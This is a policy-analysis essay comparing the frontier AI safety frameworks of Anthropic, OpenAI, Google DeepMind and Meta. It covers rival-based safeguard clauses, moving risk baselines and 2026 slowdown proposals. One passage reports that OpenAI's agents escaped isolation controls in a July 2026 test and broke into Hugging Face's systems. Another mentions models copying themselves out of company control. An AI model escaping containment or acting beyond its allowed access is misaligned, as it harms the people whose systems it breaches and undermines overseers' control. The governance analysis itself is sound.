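Other gaps are harder to defend that way. If the rival in April had been just as careful but secretive, Anthropic would have had no duty to match anything. The clauses also don't apply when every model is below the threshold. Even if Anthropic were a year ahead of everyone with a model that could help experts design new biological weapons, the lead clause would not require it to wait. It would still have to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, because that is on its own list.

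In the appendix, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that no scenario covers. The company clarified this in April and said it had been equally free to pause under version 3.0. The sentence doesn't require Anthropic to pause, but it makes it harder for anyone, including Anthropic, to treat the three scenarios as a complete list of reasons to do so.

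Anthropic has since used this freedom. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. The pause may test Mowshowitz's prediction that Anthropic would almost always cite worse companies as an excuse for carrying on. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit the mistake publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost.

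### Who is a competitor?

Anthropic's policy never defines "competitor". It uses the word in the title of the appendix and in all three scenarios, but the paragraph that introduces the scenarios refers to "other relevant AI developers". The introduction to the policy refers to "other frontier AI developers", and the rules on marginal risk refer to "relevant competitors".

These labels could refer to different groups. In ordinary usage, a competitor is a firm that seeks the same customers. A government laboratory or a charity that gives its models away might not be a competitor, but either could be a relevant AI developer. Either would also have been an "actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" under version 2.1. The word "relevant" seems to exclude some developers, but Anthropic doesn't say which ones or why.

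The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so in practice that person would decide which rivals count. The policy doesn't require the officer to use the same list of rivals each time. Anthropic could count a distant rival when that would end its duty to delay, and ignore the same rival when looking for safeguards to copy. There's no evidence that it has done this, but outsiders would have no list to check against.

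### Counting a foreign or open-weight developer

None of Anthropic's labels for competitors excludes a developer for being foreign or for publishing its weights. If Anthropic counts a Chinese company that is close behind, Anthropic's duty to delay ends, just as it would if the company were American.

Under the matching clause, Anthropic would have no duty to match if it could not reliably examine a foreign laboratory's safeguards, even if those safeguards were excellent. Better inspection could solve this problem without any change to the safeguards.

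An open-weight developer is a harder case. The matching duty would remain in force only if the developer could make a strong argument, "in the spirit of" Anthropic's recommendations, that catastrophic risk from its model is contained. Those recommendations are largely about stopping people from stealing the weights or getting around restrictions on the model's use, and a developer that publishes its weights gives up both kinds of control.

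The developer might try to show that the model had never learned anything dangerous. That would be difficult for a model that can automate AI research, because Anthropic worries about the same ability that makes the model useful.

Because released weights can't be withdrawn, a single open-weight release at this level could permanently stop the matching clause from applying, unless Anthropic decided that the developer wasn't a relevant competitor. For now, the high threshold probably excludes most open-weight developers, though whether DeepSeek is close enough to count is left for later.

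### Going ahead because others are dangerous too

The rules for risk reports still reflect the reasoning behind the old footnote. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It has promised to disclose when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited.

Anthropic has further duties if it concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is low. It must then publish a competitive landscape analysis comparing the abilities and safeguards of its current and future models with those of relevant competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what good would come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and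 encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. A minor role would require the written analysis but not their approval, and Anthropic decides whether the role is major or minor.

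In some ways this is stricter than the old footnote. The Trust now has to agree, whereas version 2.1 only required Anthropic to consult it about a change to the policy. Anthropic must also put its comparison with rivals in writing, and that analysis may be the only place where it has to reveal which developers it counts. But the duty to seek regulation is weaker. Anthropic once promised to invest significantly in making the case for it to the US government, and now only has to report what steps it took.

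The class of rivals is also wider here than in the lead and matching clauses, because no capability filter applies. In a footnote, Anthropic says marginal risk analysis takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Models with published weights fit that description best, so a small open-weight developer that had no effect on Anthropic's duty to delay could still help to justify a release. But the word "unavoidably" ought to rule out some comparisons, such as with a dangerous model that a rival has announced for next month, because someone might still persuade the rival to wait.

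Mowshowitz sees little reason to rely on the Trust, given its membership and Anthropic's record. Williams and Freund are more positive about the reports, which also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they warn that Anthropic still evaluates itself and chooses what to redact. It has to get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one. They also doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would alarm people as much as a pause would.

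### Outsiders that raise the requirement

In one part of the policy, Anthropic recommends stronger security when some developers are outside any safety agreement. For models that can automate research, it recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Anthropic gives similar advice for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons.

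If a careless developer steals a careful developer's model, it can run the model without the original safeguards. The careful developer therefore has to protect its weights against the strongest thief outside the agreement, however well its partners behave. If that thief is a laboratory with the help of a state intelligence service, the standard will probably be about RAND's level 4. If the laboratory joined a credible regime, the others could worry about it less. Anthropic doesn't say what would make a regime credible.

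This is on the list for the whole industry, so it doesn't directly raise Anthropic's floor. It does affect the lead clause, because the argument Anthropic must make there has to follow the industry list. Suppose a state-backed laboratory refuses to join any agreement. While the laboratory is far behind in AI but good at stealing, Anthropic needs better security before it can stop delaying. Once the laboratory is about to build a highly capable model of its own, Anthropic no longer has to delay, even without that security.

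## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its clause on other frontier developers

OpenAI still has the kind of clause that Anthropic gave up in February 2026. Its Preparedness Framework allows it to weaken its own safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous model without similar ones. The four conditions on this permission are stricter than anything in Anthropic's old footnote, but they offer the least protection when the other developer publishes its model's weights.

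### Where the clause came from

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, labelled "Beta", in December 2023. Goldman and Kahn (2025) note in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company promised at the time not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, dropped the low and medium levels. It kept High and Critical as capability levels and made release depend on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the resulting risk. It also added a section on marginal risk, which contains the clause on other frontier developers.

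OpenAI worded the clause in two ways on the same day. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the clause applies if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". In the framework itself, it is enough for the other developer to "develop or release" a system with High or Critical capability. The framework is the policy, so its wider wording presumably governs.

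### Which developers and models count

OpenAI doesn't define "frontier AI developer". In the framework's list of changes, it refers instead to "another actor" that releases a system OpenAI "would assess" as High or Critical. On that wording, any organisation could count, whatever its size or country, once OpenAI judges that its model has reached either capability level.

The word "frontier" could still exclude some companies that release dangerous systems. For example, a small company might download another firm's open-weight model, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and release the modified version. That company would hardly have developed a frontier model, so OpenAI might ignore it or blame the original developer.

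OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Soon afterward, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies use technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations. The framework does not require OpenAI to use the word as narrowly for its rivals as it did for itself.

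The framework covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, so internal use counts. This makes sense because a thief could steal an unreleased model, and the model could do damage by itself. OpenAI's own requirements also begin before release, with security controls for any High model. Publishing weights clearly counts as a release. OpenAI says that it would test a model more severely before publishing its weights, by retraining it as an attacker might.

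The announcement uses "high-risk" as shorthand for the High level of ability in one of three areas. The biology threshold appeared earlier. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In AI self-improvement, a High model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI tracks these areas because they could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

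The clause applies separately to each area of risk, so another company's release of a dangerous hacking model doesn't permit OpenAI to weaken its safeguards against biological weapons. A rival's model that is good only at political propaganda can't trigger the clause, because OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in the framework.

Rivals also mostly can't change whether OpenAI's own model counts as High, because OpenAI compares help with biology to the tools of 2021 and help with research to the conditions of 2024. Cybersecurity is a possible exception, because its threshold refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date. Under a literal reading, a model wouldn't qualify on that ground if someone else's open-weight model had already removed the bottleneck. OpenAI probably doesn't mean this, but a date would have removed the ambiguity.

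### What "comparable" leaves open

A rival's safeguards must be comparable to the ones OpenAI has "committed to", which may not be the ones it currently uses. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that OpenAI hardly says how sure it must be that a safeguard works. This makes the standard for judging a rival's safeguards vague.

OpenAI groups its defences against malicious users under three claims: that the model won't give dangerous help even to someone trying to trick it, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, and that only trustworthy people have access. One of these can be enough for a given danger. If OpenAI relies on monitoring and a rival relies on identity checks, the framework has no scale for deciding whether the two are comparable.

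An open-weight developer is easier to judge, because it gives up monitoring and control over access, and users can often train away the model's refusals. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is the main protection on OpenAI's list that might still work after the weights are published. Without it, an open-weight model at the High level would almost automatically lack comparable safeguards.

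At the Critical level, there was very little to compare in 2025, because OpenAI had promised only to halt development until it had written its standards. It listed that halt among its safeguard guidelines, so a rival that kept developing a Critical model might have given OpenAI grounds to relax the halt. The clause's conditions make the permission narrower than Goldman and Kahn's reading, which is that OpenAI might release a Critical model if a rival already had.

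### The four conditions

The framework requires OpenAI to first "rigorously confirm" what has happened. The announcement is more demanding because OpenAI must confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed", and a careless release that gives nobody useful help would not meet that test. Under either version, a rumour should not be enough for OpenAI to lower its minimum safeguards.

A high standard of evidence protects OpenAI's minimum safeguards much better when the rival is secretive than when it is open. If the rival sells access to its model, OpenAI can test from outside whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but it can't see the rival's monitoring or internal security, so it would be hard to confirm that those are missing. If the rival publishes the weights, OpenAI can download the model, retrain it and measure what it will do.

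OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, though it doesn't have to name the other developer or list the safeguards it is dropping. This condition makes using the clause embarrassing. If OpenAI has to announce weaker protection against biological weapons, it will think about how customers and legislators might react. But the condition doesn't limit how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards in response to another developer.

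The third condition is that the adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This is the strongest of the four because OpenAI's models may be more capable than the outsider's and reach many more people. Applied strictly, it would let OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to an outsider only where the outsider's model already gave the same people the same help. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself, has set no figure for "meaningfully" and hasn't promised to publish its full reasoning.

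Finally, OpenAI must stay "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. The framework doesn't specify how much more protective, or with whom OpenAI will share the information. This condition prevents OpenAI from becoming as careless as the other developer, but it also ties OpenAI's minimum to that developer's level. If the other developer is open-weight, almost any monitoring is more protective than none, so OpenAI could remove most of its defences and still satisfy this condition, though it should then fail the third.

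### Who judges

OpenAI judges all four conditions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the chief executive, or someone they choose, decides. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. A committee of the Board can review decisions, and the Board can reverse them.

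OpenAI can invoke the clause without the agreement of any outside body. Anthropic, by contrast, needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust when marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed. Stein-Perlman expects OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants and doubts that any of its internal bodies would object successfully.

Somebody also has to test a rival's model and estimate how much it has changed the total risk, and there is some doubt about who would do this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

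A rival can also influence OpenAI without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group routinely considers other companies' models before a release. A careless release by another company raises what OpenAI calls the "baseline risk from other deployments", so the group might accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI doesn't attach the four conditions to this review, so it would not have to announce an adjustment or remain more protective than any rival.

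OpenAI may intend the review only to supply facts for decisions under the clause, but it doesn't say so. It promises to publish its reasons for major releases, redacted where it thinks necessary, so readers might learn from them if it used a rival's conduct to justify a release.

### Has OpenAI used the clause?

As of early December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause. Since OpenAI would have to acknowledge an adjustment, its silence is fairly good evidence that it hasn't made one. That silence is weaker evidence about the ordinary review, where comparisons with rivals could have had some influence without an announcement.

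OpenAI's disclosures point towards stronger safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it planned additional protections in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since.

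Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classed as Critical. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also delayed some of Astra's training and its release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. OpenAI could have looked for a less careful rival to justify avoiding some of this expense, but it cited none.

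This record covers a period when OpenAI was at or near the front of the field, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a careless rival overtook it.

### The clause in OpenAI's current policies

The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September, it linked to the April 2025 version, and no replacement had appeared by early December.

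The new version could keep the clause, tighten it or drop it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that there was an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". The company also expects advanced hacking abilities to spread soon beyond a few leading American laboratories. If it is right, the events that could trigger the clause will become more common.

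OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has no clause that lowers its requirements when a rival is careless. OpenAI wrote this second document to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, if the risk that remains after OpenAI applies its own safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further protections.

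When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so both documents apply. The newer one may limit how OpenAI can use the clause, because it covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths. Even if OpenAI judged that weakening a safeguard hadn't raised the danger of an attack killing thousands, under the newer document it would still have to find the risk of an attack killing 200 people acceptable.

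This protection is limited because OpenAI also decides what is acceptable under the newer document. But adding a lowering clause there would be a material change, which OpenAI would have to present to the Board's safety committee, and it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

### Tegmark's objection and OpenAI's answer

When the clause appeared, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused AI companies of racing to build uncontrollable machines despite admitting the danger. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, also expected a race to the bottom and said the clause showed that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone". He thought competitive pressure governed the company's decisions.

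Neither critic discusses the four conditions in the remarks Goldman and Kahn quote. OpenAI answers the criticism in the clause itself, saying it would stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Goldman and Kahn quote no separate reply to Tegmark.

The answer guards against the simplest race, in which each company copies the most careless one. It doesn't stop a slower decline, because a company can stay slightly safer than its rivals while its own safeguards weaken a lot. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent that, and the public would have to trust OpenAI's assessment of whether the condition is met.

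Stein-Perlman takes a middle position, calling the section on marginal risk good and particularly liking the promise to remain more protective and share evidence of it. Stein-Perlman doesn't trust OpenAI to keep that promise, but thinks that making it publicly is better than the alternative. The clause could also make it easier for OpenAI to admit it if its safeguards are ever inadequate, which is an advantage over a stricter policy that a company would break without telling anyone.

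OpenAI has since offered another answer, which is to raise its rivals' safeguards by law. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had proposed wider safety requirements in California, which could force competitors to spend much more. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, said smaller firms may be less able than OpenAI to absorb the cost. The proposal could therefore raise minimum safety standards and also help OpenAI commercially.

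The national safety requirements OpenAI wants might not reach the developers that matter most for the clause, because they would apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. A smaller developer could be exempt and still publish a model that reaches the High level.

### What one careless release does to another firm's safeguards

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a careless release elsewhere could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Suppose 100 people a year try to use OpenAI's model for a serious attack, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. Then another developer publishes the weights of a model that gives the same help, and 80 of those 90 people switch to it. OpenAI's safeguards now prevent only 10 attacks a year.

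The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should remove the safeguards, because the 10 attacks they still prevent could each kill thousands of people. The case for lowering them is strong only if nearly everyone would switch, or if the safeguards block much valuable work.

Now suppose the careless developer sells access to a closed model. The same 80 people may switch to it at first, but the developer can still repair the model or withdraw it. Stein-Perlman thinks people would probably notice small-scale misuse of such a model before any large-scale misuse. If the developer fixes the problem after three months, OpenAI's original safeguards go back to stopping 90 attacks a year. But if OpenAI has removed those safeguards in the meantime, attackers could use its model instead.

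The clause doesn't commit OpenAI to restoring its safeguards once the other developer has improved, or to reviewing an adjustment after a fixed time. A closed model is a poor reason for a lasting reduction in safeguards, because its developer can withdraw it unless someone has stolen the weights.

Even an open-weight release doesn't weaken every safeguard permanently. It provides only the published model's capabilities, so safeguards on a more capable successor keep most of their value. In cybersecurity, the published model may also become less useful to attackers as defenders repair the flaws it can find. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to help defenders do this before offensive abilities become widely available. Instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date in the same way, so an open-weight release in biology could weaken other firms'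 safeguards for longer.

The argument fails altogether for safeguards against a model that acts on its own. During an internal security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Containing those agents would have been just as useful if another developer had carelessly released a model. Yet OpenAI's clause covers all the safeguards in a capability area, including those that keep its own models under control.

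## Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks: wide adoption and tools already available

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta have no separate clause about careless rivals, but rivals still affect their frameworks in less obvious ways. Google argues that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and it compares its models with those already on the market. Meta used to ask whether a model enabled something that nothing else did, so the answer depended on what others had released. It has largely dropped that test.

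### What Google says about wide adoption

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published in April. It was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. In the framework, Google writes that its adoption of certain safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Similarly, it writes that its recommendations for protecting model weights from theft will work only if "the entire frontier AI field" applies them, and will be "of limited social utility if not".

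These claims are about what safeguards achieve, and Google doesn't say it will drop a safeguard if others fail to adopt it. But a company that calls an expensive precaution nearly useless unless others adopt it too can use that claim to justify not paying for it.

It isn't clear how wide the adoption has to be. Google first wants developers to apply the safeguards "broadly", which would allow for a few holdouts, but in the next sentence it wants "all relevant organizations" to do so. It doesn't define "relevant", and it exempts neither foreign developers nor those that publish their weights. The passage covers only models that reach a critical capability level, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, so a developer of weaker models can decline to adopt the safeguards without affecting Google's argument.

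On the strict reading, adoption is still incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that only five of the nine companies it graded had published a safety framework. The other four, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, had only signed general commitments. A company can protect its models well without publishing a framework, but other companies would find it hard to know whether it does.

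Whether one holdout defeats the purpose depends on how attackers behave. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and each has a 10% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 41%. If four companies cut their own chance to 1% and the fifth does nothing, the overall chance falls to about 14%. If all five made the cut, it would fall to about 5%, so the four achieve about three-quarters of the possible reduction without the holdout.

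That assumes thieves don't switch targets. If they move from the four to the fifth and raise its chance of a theft to 35%, the total is about 38% and the improvement almost disappears. So Google's "only if all" is about right for determined thieves who can choose their target, but too pessimistic for other thieves.

Wide adoption matters most for the most burdensome security measures. Google recommends security at RAND's level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers, but stresses that the whole field must adopt that level.

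### How Google counts other companies' models

Google measures how much a model helps with weapons, hacking or manipulation compared with a world without generative AI. Another company's release therefore can't stop a Google model from reaching a threshold. It can only affect Google's next decision, which is whether the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable.

At that point Google may consider whether another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker protections. If so, Google regards its own release as less likely to add much risk. One such model seems to be enough, wherever it comes from, but it has to be publicly available. OpenAI's clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released.

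Google makes this comparison only for risks from deliberate misuse. Its list of factors for models that might undermine human control or speed up AI research doesn't include other companies' models. OpenAI's clause doesn't exclude these risks.

The security comparison has no such limit. Google recommends a level of security for each critical threshold, but it can also judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds "the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities". If Google and two rivals all have models that call for level 4 but have reached only level 3, each could call its security adequate by pointing to the other two, even if none of them is reckless. OpenAI's clause would not allow this, because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the developer it cites.

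An open-weight model is the extreme case, since its weights have no protection against theft. If it is as capable as Google's model, a thief gains very little by stealing Google's, so the argument for relaxing security is sound with respect to theft. But Google notes that security also guards against a model copying itself out of the company's control, a danger that the open-weight model does not reduce.

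Google doesn't promise to announce when it has relied on a comparison. It leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

The previous version dates from September 2025. Google's list of changes since then doesn't include the passage on wide adoption, but it does include stronger security for models that cross the weapons, hacking and manipulation thresholds. Google now recommends what it calls Security Level 2+, which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It raised its own standard without waiting for other companies, despite its argument about wide adoption. Level 2+ is far cheaper than level 4, though, and Google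 will be more tempted to use that argument when the security costs more.

### Meta's change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta mainly asked whether a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta defines as being "an essential controlling factor" in the outcome. In version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, Meta mainly asks whether the model could "substantially contribute to" one, which requires only that the model be "a material factor".

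Suppose criminals use a Meta model to break into a hospital's network, but could have gotten the same help from another developer's free model. Meta's model was a material factor because they used it, but it was hardly essential.

A test of unique enablement therefore counts every tool that people can already get, including open-weight models, without naming any rivals. Each new release anywhere can raise the level of ability that a model needs before its developer has to call it dangerous. Unlike OpenAI under its clause, the developer only has to show that the help is available, not that anyone was careless.

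Meta still uses the old phrase, "uniquely enable", in one part of its definition of Critical, its highest level of risk. A model is Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk in the deployment it has planned. If an open-weight model already gives the same help, deploying Meta's model wouldn't uniquely enable the catastrophe, and the model may count only as High. Meta would then need safeguards before deploying the model but could go on developing it.

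Meta also changed which models the framework covers, and this may matter as much. The 2025 version applied to models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced ones in existence. Read literally, it would not have covered a dangerous Meta model that only equalled a rival's, so a competitor's release could have taken Meta's next model out of the framework. The new version covers any model likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, regardless of what rivals have built.

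Some comparisons with existing tools remain, and they don't all use the same baseline. Meta considers only "net new" catastrophes, meaning those that people could not cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so rivals' models don't count as existing tools. But Meta also runs uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the new model and without it. In these, the group without the new model can use "existing AI models". A model could therefore look dangerous by the first standard and harmless by the second, and Meta doesn't explain which standard would prevail.

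A rival's release could also increase the danger that Meta finds in its own models. Meta tests them with outside software that could make them more capable, and may examine what an attacker could do by splitting a task between several models.

### How a moving baseline works

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task using textbooks and the internet. Five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by eight percentage points. Every developer has promised to treat a model as dangerous if it adds at least 15 points.

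| Model | Novices who succeed | Added to textbooks and internet | Added to the best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Second | 26% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Third | 34% | 24 points | 8 points |
| Fourth | 42% | 32 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 50% | 40 points | 8 points |

Every model from the second onwards counts as dangerous when compared with textbooks and the internet, but none does when compared with the best model already available, even though novices have become five times as likely to succeed.

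The baseline depends on whether the earlier models are open. If the fourth developer sells access to its model and withdraws that access after an accident, the baseline falls back to 34%, so the fifth model adds 16 points and counts as dangerous. If the fourth developer published the weights, the baseline stays at 42% permanently.

Google and Meta could each raise this baseline. Google can accept lower security for a model if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, and Meta lists open release among its options. If either company published a powerful model, any developer that compares its models with available tools, including the company itself, could cite it.

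### The July 2026 index on weakened pledges

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally when their models approached danger thresholds. One of its seven reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind reverse the change. It also said it was unclear which body at the company could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

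Meta's list of changes supports the finding about Meta. At the Critical level, the prescribed measure changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". At the High level, it changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Yet *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) describes the new version as "more rigorous". That is partly right, because Meta now has to treat more models as dangerous, but it may go ahead with any of them once its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

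How much that protects people depends on the safeguards. For example, Meta would require a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test on biological weapons. When testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals, the minimum would drop to 40%, which would allow up to 60% of the answers to be unsafe. These minimums don't depend on what rivals do, although Meta can revise them.

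A reviewer also complained that "all the developers" leave themselves free not to apply their rules strictly "when competitors do not apply similar practices". The institute concluded that this encourages a collective race to the bottom. The description fits Google's comparison of security levels fairly well. It fits Meta less well, because although Meta seems to have loosened its pledge, its current framework doesn't make its safeguards conditional on what competitors do.

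Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several prominent reviewers on its panel share its concerns. But the panel graded companies on more than pauses. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition, partly because it described its risks in more detail.

### For and against comparing with what is available

The case for a moving baseline is that a safeguard has drawbacks even when it doesn't reduce risk. It frustrates honest users and can slow a company's own research. Google cites these "innovation costs" to explain why it recommends no more than Level 2+ for hacking. Meta similarly wants safeguards that control serious risks without eliminating the benefits that justified building the model.

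The objection is that small additions accumulate, as they do in the table. The second developer might have held its model back if it had expected the third to do the same. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, put the complaint more strongly in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the results, saying companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Google and Meta would reject that description, since both require the risk to be acceptable before a release. However, Google may call a risk acceptable partly because other public models already pose it.

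A firm that wants to account for available tools would do better to follow Google's order than Meta's old one. Google first decides whether a model is dangerous by a standard that doesn't depend on other releases, and only then considers whether those releases make its own matter less. It also aims to inform governments when a model past a critical threshold poses a serious risk that safeguards haven't addressed. A developer that judged danger only by comparison with the best available model might never find such a risk to report.

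## The 2026 proposals to slow down and whom each one includes

The clauses in company frameworks mostly concern safeguards for particular models. During 2026, people in and around the AI industry began proposing to slow down the whole field. The choice of rivals matters even more for these proposals, because a firm that slows down falls behind every rival that doesn't. Five proposals appeared between May and September, and each included a different set of developers.

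| Proposal | Who counts | Who is left out | How anyone would check | Does one absentee cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' walkout (May) | Staff of seven laboratories, two of them Chinese | All other developers, including Mistral | Work email addresses, to confirm who has signed | Depends on the threshold |
| Anthropic Institute's statement (June) | Developers "at or near the frontier" | Developers further behind | Rivals must slow down "verifiably" | Yes, if it is near the frontier |
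| Pacing the Frontier (July) | No named developers | Nobody in particular | Tools that don't exist yet | There is no duty to cancel |
| Amodei's plan (September) | Anthropic, then firms in democracies, then authoritarian states | Depends on the step | Evaluators working inside companies | Not the first step, but a fast Chinese rival limits the second |
| White House Accord (September) | Six American companies | All foreign developers and the other American ones | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No |

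### A walkout by researchers

In May 2026 a proposal appeared online for individual researchers, not companies, to promise to stop improving AI models for a set number of months if enough colleagues across the leading laboratories promised the same. They could take unpaid leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything but safety research. The idea came partly from biologists who had voluntarily stopped working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

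The proposal listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Its author wondered whether Western researchers would still take part if the list left out the two Chinese companies. Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek might find it harder to join, since they could face government scrutiny and worse consequences than losing a job.

Whether an absent laboratory would matter depends on what counts as "enough" colleagues. Suppose each of the seven employs 1,000 researchers, and the walkout begins once 30% of all researchers, or 2,100 people, have signed. The five Western laboratories could reach that number alone with 420 signatures each. But if the walkout requires 30% at every laboratory, it cannot begin until 300 people at DeepSeek have signed.

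The organisers would publish each laboratory's tally under a label such as "Org. A" to protect the people who signed. A researcher might see that one organisation had 125 pledges and another had none, but couldn't tell whether the second was DeepSeek or Meta. Anyone who wanted to join only if the Chinese laboratories did couldn't decide from these tallies.

An American laboratory could also undermine the pause. One reader of the proposal pointed out that the best model at the time scored 160 on an index of AI ability, while Meta's best scored 155 and xAI's 154. The leading score was rising by about 13.6 points a year, so Meta was a little over four months behind. If the more careful laboratories stopped for a year, Meta and xAI would have ample time to pass them. The reader concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI.

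### Slowing down if others verifiably do

In June, the Anthropic Institute, the part of Anthropic that studies how AI affects society, said that Anthropic expects to slow down or pause if developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably do so.

This filter is based on capability and doesn't mention countries, so a Chinese or open-weight developer counts if its models are good enough. Who counts depends heavily on what "near" means. If it means within three months of the best model, the class might contain only a few American companies. A one-year limit also includes several Chinese companies, any of which could keep the condition from being met.

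The statement also differs from the matching clause in Anthropic's policy because it depends on how fast rivals are moving rather than how careful they are. Anthropic would be free to continue if a careful rival kept up its pace, while a careless rival that had merely run short of chips might count as having slowed down. The word "expect" also makes the statement weaker than a promise.

### Pacing the Frontier

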